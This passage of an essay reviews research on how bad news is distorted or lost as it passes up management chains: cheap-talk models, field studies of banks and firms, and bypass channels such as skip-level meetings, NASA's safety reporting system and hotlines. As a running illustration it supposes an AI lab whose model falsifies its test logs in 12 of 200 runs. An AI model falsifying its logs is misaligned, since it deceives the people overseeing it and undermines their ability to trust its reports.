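Widening spans to shorten the chain has a similar drawback. At 3,000 people, raising the span from seven to ten removes a little over half a handover on average. If managers with ten reports listen less carefully than managers with seven, so that *r* falls from 0.80 to 0.77, that cancels the benefit of the shorter chain.

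According to a more recent Econlib article on experts inside bureaucracies, an organization gathers more information in total as it grows but transmits it less reliably, so some intermediate size should be best. If each employee knows one important thing, 32 of 50 things reach the top of the small company and about 1,200 of 3,000 reach the top of the large one. The chief executive of the large company learns more in total, but a single researcher's finding is more than a third less likely to reach the top than it would be in the small company.

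Nor could anyone absorb 1,200 things. The Nautilus Institute's *Axiom 6* cites a rule from Downs's book that the longer messages are on average, the fewer people an official can hear from in a given period. If 2,401 front-line employees each write one page a week, and every manager reads seven pages and writes one, the chief executive has seven pages to read after four handovers, or 0.3 percent of what the front line wrote. So *r* is useful only as a measure of what the chief executive needed to know, and somebody has to judge what that was.

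### What a skeptical superior can correct

Superiors know that reports lean toward good news, and many discount what they hear. How well this works depends on how the information was altered.

Suppose a project is four months late, and the reported delay shrinks by half a month at each of five handovers. The chief executive hears that the project is one and a half months late. But if the chief executive knows that everyone shades by the same half month, they can add back two and a half months and get the right answer. Constant shading therefore does no harm to a reader who knows about it, however long the chain is.

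Real managers shade by different amounts. If the average is half a month and the standard deviation is also half a month, the corrected figure has a standard deviation of about 1.1 months after five handovers, compared with 0.5 after one. This error grows only with the square root of the number of handovers, because the differences between managers who shade more than average and those who shade less partly cancel out. A mistake about the average grows faster, in direct proportion to the number of handovers. A chief executive who thinks managers take off 0.7 months each, when they take off 0.5 on average, will overestimate the delay by about a month after five handovers.

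Thresholds permanently remove information. Suppose managers shade as before but write "green" whenever the figure they would report is under one month, and nobody reopens a green report. After one handover, green can mean any delay up to a month and a half. After five, it can mean any delay up to three and a half months. A project that is three months late is first reported as a number, which someone could correct for shading, but it reaches the chief executive as "green", with no number left to correct.

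*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* distinguishes economic models in which people can withhold information but not lie from models in which they can say anything. When people cannot lie, a chief executive who knows that a test took place can take a missing result as a bad sign. The chief executive of the invented lab cannot draw this conclusion because they do not know there was a test.

Discounting also distorts honest reports. If superiors routinely add half a month to every figure, a manager who honestly reports four months will leave them believing four and a half. To be understood correctly, the manager has to understate the figure like everyone else.

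### Advisers who want something

Once superiors discount reports and subordinates know it, each side is responding to the other. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models this situation with a well-informed sender who advises a decision-maker and wants somewhat different things. Economists call such models *cheap talk* because lying carries no penalty in itself. In equilibrium, where neither side could do better by changing only its own behavior, the sender never gives an exact figure and reports only which of several ranges the truth lies in. The theorem has held up, although Kono and Kandori (2021) had to correct its proof.

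Wolitzky's (2024) lecture notes on cheap talk, *Lecture 4* of an MIT course, include a case that is easy to restate as a budget request. A project manager knows how good a project's prospects are on a scale from 0 to 100, with every value equally likely. The department head wants a budget equal to that value, and the manager wants 10 more. Each person's loss is proportional to the square of the gap between the actual budget and the one they want.

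If the department head believed exact figures, a manager whose project has prospects of 50 would report 60. The head would learn to subtract 10, the manager would start adding 20, and soon the figures would mean nothing. A cruder report can stay informative. The manager calls the project "weak" if its prospects are below 30 and "sound" otherwise, and the head sets the budget at the average for that group, which is 15 or 65. A manager whose project has prospects of 20 wants a budget of 30. Saying "weak" brings a budget of 15, which is too little, but "sound" would bring 65, which is much further off, so the manager admits that the project is weak. At prospects of exactly 30, the manager finds the two budgets equally unattractive, so the line falls there.

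The closer the manager's interests are to the department head's, the more precise a believable report can be. If the manager wanted only 5 more than the head, the report could have three believable grades, divided at about 13 and 47. If the manager wanted 25 more, the head could believe nothing at all. A status system with only three colors may therefore be less crude than it looks, since demanding exact figures from a manager with the same incentives would not give the head any more information.

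In the model, the department head knows the manager's bias and allows for it, so the budgets are imprecise but right on average. Downs instead expected the people at the top to be systematically too optimistic. That would require superiors to discount the reports they receive too little, perhaps because they don't know how much their subordinates shade them, or because they like what they hear.

### Advice that passes through go-betweens

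Suppose a director sits between the manager and the department head, and wants a budget 20 higher than the head would choose. When the manager calls a project "weak", the director expects prospects of about 15 and wants a budget of 35. That is nearer to 15 than to 65, so the director passes "weak" along. Ten such directors in a row would do the same, and the department head would be no worse off than before. But a single director who wanted 30 more would want a budget of 45 for a weak project and would call every project "sound", so the head would learn nothing.

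*Hierarchical cheap talk* (Ambrus, Azevedo and Kamada, 2013) studies such chains in general. As long as nobody in the chain randomizes, the information that gets through depends on how biased each go-between is but not on their order, and adding go-betweens cannot improve it.

This differs from *rᵏ*, in which every handover does some damage. Here news can pass through a chain of any length unharmed, but one person can stop it. If we don't know who is in the chain, both models give the same formula. For example, if one manager in ten would block a piece of news, the chance that none of five managers blocks it is 0.9⁵, or 59 percent. The remedies still differ, because a company that loses some news at every handover has to improve them all or remove some, while a company with one manager blocking the news has to find that manager.

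Mahzoon (2022), in *Hierarchical Bayesian Persuasion*, reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. A worker has a suggestion or a scandal to report, and it can reach the chief executive only through a chain of supervisors, each of whom can conceal information but not add any. Mahzoon proves that any outcome of this game can also occur when only the worker conceals anything. The worker anticipates what the supervisors would withhold and leaves it out, and each supervisor then passes on everything they receive. An investigator tracing such a message would find no distortion at any handover, even though the chain had determined what the message said. Employees who stay silent because of a leader three levels up may be doing something like this.

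Mahzoon finds that when the chief executive has only two options, such as releasing a model or not, a few pivotal people determine how much information arrives, no matter how many others are in the chain. A chief executive who could choose the vice president, the last person in the chain, could make everyone below more forthcoming, because they would have to satisfy the vice president's preferences. But if two people in the chain want sharply opposed things, no information reaches the chief executive.

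Mahzoon's model assumes that everyone commits in advance to a rule for what to reveal and knows everyone else's preferences. Wolitzky remarks that the commitment assumption is often inappropriate, and it fits a nervous team lead poorly. But the idea that people edit their reports for readers higher up does not depend on the commitment assumption.

#### How a go-between can help

Adding a person to the chain can also improve the information that arrives, a surprising result that comes from uncertainty. In Vijay Krishna and John Morgan's variation on the budget example, the project manager first says only whether the prospects are below 20. If they are not, there is a five-in-nine chance of a second meeting, where the manager says whether they are below 40. The department head budgets 10 for prospects below 20, 30 for those between 20 and 40, and 70 for anything higher. If the second meeting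 doesn't happen, the head has to guess and budgets 60.

A manager with prospects of 19 wants a budget of 29 and would like to be taken for a member of the middle group. But claiming to belong there risks getting a budget of 60, which is far too much, so telling the truth is safer. A go-between who interferes at random can have the same effect as the uncertain meeting, because the interference makes exaggeration risky.

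In this example, the average squared error in the department head's budget falls by only about 3 percent, from 308 to 300. According to Wolitzky, when interests differ this little, even an ideal mediator could do no better.

A biased go-between can still be useful to the decision maker. Ivanov (2010), in *Communication via a strategic mediator*, shows that for any conflict between an expert and a decision maker, some self-interested go-between would serve the decision maker as well as the best neutral one. Liang, in *Transfer of Authority within Bureaucracy*, studies a minister who hears from a junior official only through a senior one. If the two officials have opposite biases, the senior one can filter the reports in a way that makes the junior more willing to be accurate. For example, if the junior always wants bigger budgets, the minister may be better informed with a stingy senior official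 in between than by hearing from the junior directly.

An intermediary can also protect the sender. *Bayesian Elicitation* (2019) describes a chief operating officer who would exploit anything a branch manager revealed directly, so the branch manager reveals nothing. If an intermediary observes the branch manager's decision and passes on only a recommendation, the branch manager has less to fear, and the chief operating officer learns more than by observing the decision directly. The intermediary could be a manager in the chain of command or an outside auditor.

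*Bayesian Persuasion with Mediators* (Arieli, Babichenko and Sandomirskiy, 2022) shows that a sender never does better through one mediator than through direct contact, but may do better with two mediators than with one. *Designing Communication Hierarchies* (Migrow, 2018) finds that a manager free to design the reporting lines would group employees with similar biases together.

These benefits all depend on choosing the right person or designing the right rule, and companies rarely pick a research director for having a bias opposite to the team lead's. So the models give little reason to expect an ordinary extra layer to help, though they show that it doesn't have to hurt.

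### A little sugarcoating in a simulation

In *When bad news is sugarcoated* (2013), Christina Fang, Ji-hyun Kim and Frances Milliken used a computer model to study how distorted reports affect an organization over time. Members in the model do not always tell the truth about their performance, especially when it falls short of their goals. They also influence one another, so the habit can spread. Simulated organizations with a lot of distortion tended to perform worse, but a low rate of sugarcoating was less harmful under some conditions than earlier research had suggested.

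In its summary of the simulation, Deloitte's *Ignoring bad news* (2015) puts the best rate of sugarcoating at about 10 percent. Performance improved most slowly when members never sugarcoated or always did. The explanation is *slack search*, the exploring that organizations do when they think things are going well enough to allow it. Mildly flattering reports encourage leaders to try new things, some of which work out. With too much flattery, leaders chase distant opportunities and neglect immediate problems.

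Deloitte compares the 10 percent with field studies in which 50 to 75 percent of people did not voice potential issues, and concludes that real companies are far above the best rate. The two figures measure different things. Someone who reported nine problems and kept quiet about one is counted in the 50 to 75 percent, but withheld only a tenth of what they knew.

A low rate of sugarcoating at each handover also adds up to a much higher rate across a chain. If each of five people independently sugarcoats 10 percent of the reports they pass on, 41 percent of reports will have been sugarcoated at least once by the time they reach the top. And the benefit in the simulation comes from leaders who feel confident enough to explore. That confidence may help a company looking for its next product, but it does not help a chief executive who is unaware that a model falsifies its logs.

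### Managers who expect someone else to check

So far *r* has stayed the same whatever the length of the chain, but research that began with Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz (1985) gives a reason it might rise. *The Architecture of Economic Systems* compared hierarchies with what they called polyarchies, in which any one manager can approve a project alone. In a hierarchy, as *Communication In Organizations* describes it, a project that one level accepts goes up to the next for another evaluation. Managers accept good projects more often than bad ones, but they make mistakes.

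Suppose each manager passes 80 percent of good projects and 30 percent of bad ones. Two managers in a row will pass 64 percent of the good projects and 9 percent of the bad. Five in a row will stop nearly every bad project, but also two-thirds of the good ones. Managers who understand this should relax their standards as the chain gets longer. If each of the five passed about 96 percent of good projects, 80 percent would get through. Even if this leniency meant that each manager also passed 60 percent of bad projects, only 8 percent of the bad projects would get past all five.

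In the disagreement that Reitzig and Maciejovsky describe, the information economists also base their prediction on managers' wish not to miss good projects. If managers adjusted perfectly, *r* would rise just enough to offset each new layer, and depth would do no damage. Besides the fear of being judged, the psychologists point to managers' feeling that they have little control, which makes them less interested in passing information up. Field data and experiments can help decide between these predictions.

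The economists' reasoning partly applies to warnings. The team lead is not sure whether the 12 falsified logs reflect a fault in the model or in the test. If she makes the final decision, a false alarm could delay the release for nothing. If the department head and others will review the result after her, she can pass it on more comfortably, because someone above her will probably catch a false alarm. But she might also assume that, with so many people checking, someone else will raise the problem.

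*Hierarchical Reporting, Aggregation, and Information Cascades* (2006) argues that it can help if each level forwards only its recommendation, without the details. People higher up are then less sure what the recommendation is based on, so they rely more on their own judgment and are less likely to rubber-stamp it. This does not always work, since the managers of Columbia's last flight also received little more than a conclusion and still accepted it.

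In Sah and Stiglitz's model of a hierarchy, every manager wants the company to choose well and makes only honest mistakes. A team lead with the same goal will see four more managers above her as extra chances to catch an error. If she is worried about her own standing, she may instead see them as people who could blame her for the delay.

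## Whether more layers mean less bad news at the top

In theory, adding four managers above a team lead could make her pass on more bad news or less. Several studies have tested how hierarchy affects the flow of information, but most of them tracked ideas or loan applications, and only one both counted layers and covered bad news. Layers are also hard to count.

### How researchers count layers

No public record shows who reports to whom in a large company. *Corporate Hierarchy* (Ewens and Giroud, 2025) describes how researchers work around this. Some ask companies or their consultants, which gives accurate data but covers few firms and often only part of each. For example, Rajan and Wulf counted only the levels between the chief executive and the lowest managers responsible for a profit, leaving out everyone further down (Knowledge at Wharton, *The Move from Tall to Flat*). Others sort jobs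 by official occupation codes, but these studies find at most four levels.

Ewens and Giroud inferred layers from people's job moves instead. If many people at a company move from job A to job B and few move back, B probably ranks above A. Jobs that people move between freely in both directions probably belong to the same layer. Applying this to online résumés, they estimate an average of ten layers across more than 3,100 US public companies.

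Bad news may need fewer than nine handovers to get through ten layers of this kind. For example, a researcher and a senior researcher may be a promotion apart but report to the same team lead. Ewens and Giroud point out that they do not observe who communicates with whom, so we can't tell from their count of layers how many people bad news has to pass through.

### Ideas in a consumer goods company

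Reitzig and Maciejovsky tested the economists' and psychologists' predictions at a consumer goods company with about 50,000 employees. From 2006 to 2008, any employee could submit an idea online, usually in about 50 words, and the system sent it to a middle manager. The manager could either reject the idea or pass it on, by keeping it for the local business, sending it up to superiors who judged whether the whole company could use it, or both. Employees never learned who had judged their ideas, so managers had no reason to fear offending them.

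In 9,765 of these decisions, managers in steeper business units sent fewer ideas up, even after adjustments for factors such as the idea's topic and length, the manager's experience and the unit's size. Reitzig and Maciejovsky estimate that one more manager at a unit's second-highest level would mean roughly 10 percent fewer ideas sent up. Sah and Stiglitz's reasoning predicts the opposite. Steepness made no difference to how many ideas managers kept for the local business, so managers in steeper units were not just harder to please.

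However, the study's measure of steepness depends on both the number of layers and the number of subdivisions in each. Reitzig and Maciejovsky number a unit's layers from the bottom, multiply each layer's number by the number of subdivisions it contains, and add up the results. In their example, two subdivisions above eight others score 2 × 2 + 1 × 8 = 12. Three layers with one, two and five subdivisions, from top to bottom, also score 12 (3 × 1 + 2 × 2 + 1 × 5), as does a single layer of twelve. A unit can therefore score high because it has many layers or because it has many subdivisions.

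A more serious problem is that the company had only three main business units, so the steepness score and unit size each take only three values. A formula with these two measures and a constant can reproduce any three unit averages. The data show convincingly that managers in the three units behaved differently, but they can't show that steepness was the reason, because the units also sold different products and had different leaders.

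The ideas also didn't pass through the unit's own layers, because the middle manager sent them straight to a company-wide superior. At most, the study shows that working in a steep unit makes people less willing to send things up. It doesn't show what happens to a message when several people pass it up in turn.

### Sixty students and a fee for every idea

Reitzig and Maciejovsky ran an experiment with 60 students to find out why managers might hold ideas back. In each round, a student saw ten ideas, five of them good, but knew only roughly how good each one was. Finding out exactly cost 30 units of play money per idea, and each student had 180, enough to check six. The student then chose which ideas to send to a simulated superior, who checked them again on a smaller budget. In some rounds, there was a second superior above the first. The student and the superiors shared the profits, which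 fell each time they accepted a bad idea or missed a good one.

After 20 rounds, the rules changed for two of the three groups. One group lost 400 units for sending up a bad idea, to represent the fear of being judged. The other paid 200 units for every idea it sent up, good or bad, to represent a lack of control.

In the unchanged group, students sent 0.135 more ideas per round when there was a second superior, a difference that could easily be chance. The penalty for mistakes changed this effect by −0.235, to about 0.1 fewer ideas per round, and the fee changed it by −2.150, to about 2 fewer. Reitzig and Maciejovsky conclude that lack of control discourages people far more than fear of criticism.

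I would not put it that strongly, because the two charges were very unequal. A student who had checked five ideas and knew they were good could send them all without charge under the penalty, but had to pay 1,000 units under the fee. The penalty was also a mild substitute for fear, since losing play money is not much like losing a promotion. Reitzig and Maciejovsky used money because shame is hard to produce in a laboratory and its effects vary greatly from person to person.

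The fee is also an odd way to represent lack of control, which psychologists understand as the sense that one's efforts don't affect what happens. Reitzig and Maciejovsky say the fee represents the time a manager spends answering superiors' questions about an idea, but that sounds more like an administrative burden. In their conclusion, they ask whether they captured either motive in the best way.

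Another part of the experiment's design does create something close to futility. The simulated superiors also had to pay to send ideas up, and at the prices Reitzig and Maciejovsky chose, a superior with someone above did best by forwarding nothing. Students in the fee group were then paying to send ideas that would go no further, and because they could see their earnings after each round, they had good reason to stop. The researcher at the AI lab would be in a similar position if every report brought her a week of follow-up questions and the department head never passed anything on.

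In an earlier pilot with engineering students, those with more superiors did send more ideas, as economists would predict. But they too became more cautious once Reitzig and Maciejovsky added the charges. So the economists' prediction may hold when sending something up has no downside for the sender, which is rarely true of bad news.

### Close supervision without extra layers

Hierarchy can also mean how closely bosses supervise people, regardless of the number of layers. In *The Influence of Hierarchy on Idea Generation and Selection*, Keum and See (2017) asked 101 adults to imagine being junior managers and suggest ways to protect the environment. Some saw an organization chart with a vice president at the top who would assess their work, while others saw only colleagues of equal rank. Those shown a vice president suggested 6.68 ideas on average, compared with 7.80 for the others.

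The participants then chose the best five ideas from a list that combined their own with 20 supposedly from coworkers. Those with a vice president picked coworkers' ideas 63 percent of the time, compared with 51 percent for those among equals, and outside raters found the first group's choices slightly more original. Expecting a superior to judge them seems to have made people volunteer less but also favor their own ideas less.

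Keum and See found a similar pattern at 16 brands owned by a fashion retailer, where designers rated how much authority their superiors exercised. For designs planned well before the season, brands where superiors exercised more authority had slightly worse sales of trendy clothes, which depend on new ideas, and better sales of basic ones, which depend on choosing well among old designs. These brands also had fewer flops in both categories. But all 16 brands had the same three basic layers, so the results are much more about superiors' authority than about the number of layers.

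### Bad news in Japanese business units

Kato and colleagues separately asked middle managers in 137 business units of 21 Japanese firms about ideas and bad news. On average, the managers thought the head of their unit knew 73 percent of the bad news from daily operations that the head should know. They thought the head received 51 percent of the information the managers had about the unit's strategic direction.

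These percentages don't show that bad news reaches the head more reliably than ideas do. The bad-news question covered only what the head should know, while the strategy question covered everything the manager knew, much of which the head may not need. The 73 percent also leaves out any bad news that middle managers' own staff kept from them, because the managers couldn't count it. And managers in the same unit often disagreed about these figures, especially the one for strategy.

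It is more informative to compare units with each other. This table shows how strongly several features of a unit went with each kind of information reaching its head, on a scale from −1 to 1:

| Feature of the unit | Strategic ideas | Bad news |
|---|---|---|
| More people between manager and head | −.49 | −.16 (could be chance) |
| Managers know more senior people | −.47 | −.19 |
| Bosses have more direct reports | −.21 | −.06 (could be chance) |
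| Managers help set their own goals | .33 | .10 (could be chance) |
| Managers rely more on the unit's formal plan | .24 | .38 |
| Head is more willing to listen | .30 | .18 |
| Head has more influence | .22 | .37 |

Layers matter more here for strategic information (−.49) than for bad news (−.16), and the gap is nearly four standard errors, far too large to be chance. Each additional person in between was associated with about 10 percentage points less strategic information reaching the head, but only about 2 points less bad news. When Kato and colleagues considered all seven features together, the link between layers and bad news shrank almost to zero.

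This doesn't fit well with the idea that a fixed share of bad news survives each handover. The average message in these units needed about two and a half handovers to reach the head. If 73 percent of bad news survived them, about 88 percent survived each one, and one more handover should have lowered the share reaching the head by about 9 points. The actual drop was about 2 points, and is unlikely to be more than 5 even allowing for sampling error. Errors in counting layers would make the link between layers and bad news look weaker than it is, but the link between layers and ideas showed up despite the same errors.

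However, the units were all fairly flat. The average unit had about three and a half layers, with a standard deviation of 0.64, so most of the comparison is between units with three layers and units with four. The head of a four-layer unit may still meet the people who do the work, but the chief executive of the invented six-layer lab may not. The survey can't rule out that bad news starts to disappear in hierarchies taller than the ones it covered.

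#### Plans, power and listening

When Kato and colleagues considered all seven features together, only three were still reliably linked to how much bad news reached the head. More reached the head where managers relied on the formal plan and where the head had more influence over top management, other departments and outside firms, but less did where managers knew many senior people. The last result is puzzling and may have to do with size, because managers in taller units knew more senior people and the analysis did not adjust for the number of employees, which ranged from 10 to over 6,000.

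The head's willingness to listen had no significant effect on bad news once the analysis included the other features, although it did help with ideas. Kato and colleagues conclude that a "soft" approach may not be enough to bring problems up. This seems to conflict with the Portuguese survey, in which employees with open managers reported less silence. But that survey asked employees about their own managers and their own silence, while Kato and colleagues asked a single question about how well the unit's head listened. The head may be two handovers away, and a middle manager who never speaks to the head directly has little opportunity to benefit from that listening.

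It makes sense that plans would help, because if 20 features were due by now and only 12 work, nobody has to decide whether this counts as bad news. The head's influence could help because people take problems to someone who can solve them. Both explanations are guesses, and heads who hear about problems early may also become more influential because their units do better.

### Leaders several levels up

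Besides adding handovers, more layers mean more leaders whose reactions an employee has to think about. For *Speaking Up to Higher-Ups*, Detert and Treviño interviewed people in two manufacturing units and two research units of one company. One unit in each pair had scored high on a staff survey about speaking up, and the other low.

When the interviewees talked about their immediate bosses, they mentioned futility about 1.8 times as often as fear. When they talked about leaders above their boss, fear came up more often. They thought speaking up was futile because they expected their own boss to be unable to act and leaders further up to be uninterested. Much of the fear of senior leaders seemed to be an almost automatic deference to rank, and was not a response to anything those leaders had done.

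If this is typical, adding a layer could discourage people from speaking up even if the new manager passed on every message faithfully. But Detert and Treviño compared units by how readily people spoke up, not by how many layers they had. They also found that the most influential level was plant directors in manufacturing and divisional leaders in research, because these leaders could resolve the main uncertainties in their unit's work. So replacing one powerful leader might change more than removing a layer of managers who decide very little. *Leadership in Layers*, a review by Schilpzand, Nerona and colleagues, finds that interest in skip-level leaders has grown but the research remains scattered.

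### What happened when a bank added a layer

The best evidence on adding a layer comes from *How Organizational Hierarchy Affects Information Production* (Skrastins and Vig, 2019), a study of an Indian bank with about 2,000 branches. If a branch's deposits and loans stayed above a threshold for eight straight quarters, the bank gave it a more senior manager and another managerial layer. Because a fixed rule decided this, Skrastins and Vig could compare branches that gained a layer with others in the same district at the same time. They looked at loans small enough for the lowest layer to approve, for which the change only added hierarchy.

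After a branch gained a layer, its new lending fell by 9.9 percent, and those loans had 30 percent more delinquencies. Loan sizes also became more uniform, which suggests that staff knew less about how borrowers differed. For larger loans the added layer had the opposite effect, because the branch could now approve loans that it used to send to a regional office. It made more of these loans and gathered more information about them. So information was better when the decision was made closer to the borrower.

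The new manager may also have cared more about large loans and neglected small ones, which would produce some of the same pattern. The extra layer did less damage in states where more people reported paying bribes for banking services, presumably because having another person check decisions made it harder to favor a friend.

Skrastins and Vig can't tell whether information got lost on the way up or staff collected less of it. Staff who expect a superior to overrule them have less reason to find things out. This could also keep bad news from being discovered, since a researcher might not bother to run a difficult test if she expects someone above her to dismiss the result.

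*Estimating The Effect Of Hierarchies On Information Use* (Liberti and Mian, 2006) examined how a bank used the information its loan officers collected. When someone at a higher level made the decision, it depended more on objective information and less on the loan officer's subjective judgment, and the drop was larger for more subjective information. If the same holds in an AI lab, the figure of 12 runs out of 200 has a fair chance of reaching the chief executive, but the researcher's sense that something is wrong with the model does not.

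### Why ideas and problems may behave differently

Nobody will blame a middle manager for failing to suggest a new market, but a manager who knew about a broken machine and said nothing may have to explain why. Problems also tend to come out eventually, because the machine stays broken and somebody complains, whereas an idea that no one passes on leaves no evidence that it existed. Simon's suggestion that people report what their boss would find out anyway therefore applies to many problems but hardly any ideas.

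A hierarchy can also be working well when it drops an idea. Middle managers at the consumer goods company rejected about half of the ideas they judged, and many of the rejected ideas were probably not worth passing on. If a taller hierarchy forwards fewer ideas, it may be missing opportunities or sorting more strictly. Serious problems are different, because the people at the top need to know about them even if they can't do much.

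People may also withhold ideas mainly because speaking up seems futile, and bad news more out of fear. Someone with an idea mostly risks being ignored, and each additional layer is another place where that can happen. Someone with bad news also risks blame, often from their immediate boss, who is there however many layers the company has. This would explain why, in Japan, more layers went with fewer ideas but had little to do with bad news. But the explanation fits less well with Detert and Treviño's finding that people feared leaders further up, and no study has tested it directly.

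Much depends on the kind of bad news. Kato and colleagues asked about problems in daily operations, which might show up when results are compared with a plan. The falsified logs are also bad news, but they resemble a strategic idea in several ways. The researcher is not sure what they mean, no plan sets a limit on them, and if she keeps quiet, the release will go ahead and nobody may notice for months. A warning about them could therefore be as sensitive to extra layers as the strategic ideas were, so the weak link between layers and bad news in Japan is only mildly reassuring.

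### What a decisive study would measure

Newer research on bad news has mostly looked at employees and a single leader. MacMillan, Hurst and colleagues (2020) studied 55 leaders and 214 employees to see whether rank and closeness to the leader affect which employees give warnings and whether the leader pays attention. *Can we talk?* (2021), which surveyed staff at a large health-care organization over three weeks, recommends good relationships with supervisors to make employees less reluctant to share bad news. Neither study shows how a fourth or fifth layer of management would affect the amount of bad news that reaches the top.

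To show that more layers mean less bad news at the top, researchers would need a record of what people at the bottom knew, made before anyone decided what to report. Many companies already have one in their test logs and fault-tracking systems. Researchers could check which faults were reported at each level, how long they took to get there and how serious they sounded. They would also have to track good news of similar importance for comparison.

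A test of whether extra layers reduce the bad news reaching the top would need the number of layers to vary for reasons unrelated to how the division was doing, as it nearly did at the Indian bank. A company that plans to remove a layer everywhere could first remove it in half of its divisions, chosen at random. It should keep headcount the same and record how many people report to each manager.

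Such a study would need data on many faults. Suppose the top of a division now hears about 70 percent of serious faults, and an extra layer would reduce this to 63 percent because one in ten of those reports would be lost at the added handover. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting this difference, researchers would need about 700 faults from divisions with the extra layer and 700 from divisions without it. They would need more if faults in the same division tend to have the same outcome, which is likely when one manager handles them all.

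A laboratory version would be much cheaper. Researchers could pass reports, half of them good news and half bad, up chains of two, four or six people, and let each person decide the bonus of the one below. This would leave out careers and friendships, but it could show whether the fifth person in a chain distorts a report as much as the first.

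## Channels that carry bad news around the chain of command

Removing a layer of managers takes time and gives the remaining ones more people to supervise. Many organizations instead keep the hierarchy and add a *bypass channel*, a route by which information reaches senior people without passing through the sender's own manager. The table also includes fixed triggers and audits, which can bring bad news to senior people without relying on anyone to volunteer it.

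| Channel | How it works | Problem it mainly addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Skip-level meeting | A senior leader talks with people two or more levels down | Losses at each handover |
| Confidential reporting | A third party takes the report and removes the name | Fear of punishment |
| Anonymous hotline | The sender never gives a name | Fear of exposure |
| Fixed trigger | Staff must report any result past a set limit | Softening, delay and waiting for better data |
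| Independent audit | Outsiders examine the records themselves | People who keep quiet or don't notice |

None of these does much about futility unless people can also see that somebody acts on what they report.

### What a second route adds

Suppose the team lead at the AI lab knows about the 12 falsified logs. Four handovers separate her from the chief executive, so if 80 percent of important news survives each one, her warning has a 41 percent chance of arriving. Suppose the lab then adds a second route that also delivers 41 percent of the time. If the two routes fail independently, the chance that both fail is 0.59 × 0.59, or about 35 percent, so her warning now has a 65 percent chance of arriving.

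This is true only if the two routes fail independently. In every row of the next table, each route alone still delivers 41 percent of the time, but what the two routes share changes from row to row.

| What the two routes share | Chance that at least one delivers |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 65% |
| A vice president who forwards 80% of what arrives | 61% |
| A sender who half the time is too afraid to tell anyone | 48% |
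| A vice president who is the only obstacle | 41% |

In the third row, each route delivers 82 percent of the time when the sender is willing to speak, so together they deliver 0.5 × (1 − 0.18²), or 48 percent. Most of the gain from a second route is lost because half the time she is too afraid to use either one. In the last row, the second route adds nothing, because the vice president stops 59 percent of warnings whichever way they come. Something like this happened during Columbia's last flight, when engineers made three separate requests for pictures of the wing and the chair of one management team ended the effort. A company therefore needs to know where its first route fails before it builds a second.

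### Skip-level meetings

A researcher who meets the research director every month can report news without going through the team lead and the department head. The news then needs three handovers to reach the chief executive instead of five, which raises its chance of arriving from 33 to 51 percent at the same survival rate per handover. If the news travels by both routes, the chance is 58 percent. It can't exceed 64 percent because both routes share the last two handovers.

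The case for skip-level meetings assumes that the researcher is as willing to tell the director bad news as to tell her team lead, and she may not be. When Detert and Treviño's interviewees explained their silence toward leaders above their boss, they mentioned fear more often than futility. A skip-level meeting can therefore reduce the number of people the news passes through but make the researcher less willing to report it.

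Companies that hold meetings between employees and leaders above their boss are relying mostly on common sense, because there is little direct evidence on whether the meetings work. Friebel and Raith (2001), in *Abuse of Authority and Hierarchical Communication*, found that research on upward communication had almost entirely ignored this kind of contact, and a later review by Schilpzand and colleagues still found the work scattered.

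### How aviation protects people who report

On December 1, 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountaintop on its approach to Dulles Airport in Virginia, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline told its own pilots, but there was no system for telling pilots at other airlines. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) recounts how the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, then asked NASA to run a reporting system. The FAA pays for it, but NASA has no part in punishing pilots.

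According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, two analysts read each report within five working days, and an analyst may telephone the sender to clarify something. The staff then return the strip of the form that carries the sender's name, which serves as proof of having reported. They remove other identifying details and destroy the original. If the FAA later finds that the sender broke a rule, it will not fine the sender or suspend their license, provided that the violation was inadvertent and involved no crime or accident, the sender reported it within ten days, and the FAA has found no other violation by the sender in the past five years.

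The protection and its deadline therefore give people a reason to report promptly. NASA says the system has never revealed a reporter's identity.

NASA knows who sent a report just long enough to ask follow-up questions, which would be impossible if reports were anonymous. *Development and implementation of a radiation therapy incident learning system* describes a hospital where staff decided against anonymous reports partly for this reason. They also worried that merely offering anonymity would suggest that people who reported had something to fear.

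Sorting the reports takes a lot of work, and NASA employs experienced pilots, controllers and mechanics to do it. NASA now generally receives more than 10,000 reports a month, and it has issued about 8,150 alerts from a total of 2.3 million, or roughly one for every 280 reports. A chief executive who had to read 280 reports to find one urgent problem would soon stop reading. Reports that don't lead to an alert still feed a database and research studies.

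NASA can't order anyone to fix a problem, but it sends alerts to organizations that can act, and some of them respond. After a 2023 alert, for example, the Los Angeles airport said it would enlarge and move a painted X so that pilots would not mistake a closed piece of pavement for one in use. But NASA concedes that nobody can know how many accidents the system has prevented.

The comparison with an AI lab also has a limit. NASA (2021) describes the system as a way to learn about safety and says it is not a whistleblowing system. A pilot who misread an instruction needs protection from the regulator, whereas the researcher has broken no rule and may need protection from her own superiors.

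### Hotlines and plausible deniability

Anonymous hotlines are supposed to provide that protection. Since 2002, American law has required public companies to have an internal reporting system. *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (Stubben and Welch, 2020) analyzed nearly two million reports to more than 1,000 of these companies. Companies with more reports later had fewer government fines and major lawsuits, and the amounts were smaller.

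Stubben and Welch gave figures from an earlier version of the study in *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018). Companies with hotline use one standard deviation higher had 6.9 percent fewer pending lawsuits over the next three years and paid 20.4 percent less in settlements. This fits the idea that hotlines let managers deal with problems early. If more reports mainly reflected more wrongdoing, companies with more reports should have had more lawsuits.

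The study doesn't prove that hotline use reduces lawsuits. Companies that used their hotlines more were also more profitable, and those with weak corporate governance used them less, so good management could explain both the heavier hotline use and the fewer lawsuits. The study also can't show whether any report reached the top of a company.

Most hotline reports (54.9 percent) concerned personnel matters such as harassment and discrimination. Only 0.7 percent concerned accounting, the subject the law was meant to address. A warning that logs were falsified in 12 of 200 runs would arrive among these complaints, and the person sorting them might not know how serious it was. Stubben and Welch add that some employees may file frivolous complaints, and that managers may worry about creating records that a court could demand.

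A company can also have a hotline that nobody uses. In an article published by NAVEX Global (2018), the hotline provider that supplied the data, the researchers said that many executive teams aimed for zero reports. A company can easily reach that target by not telling employees that the hotline exists.

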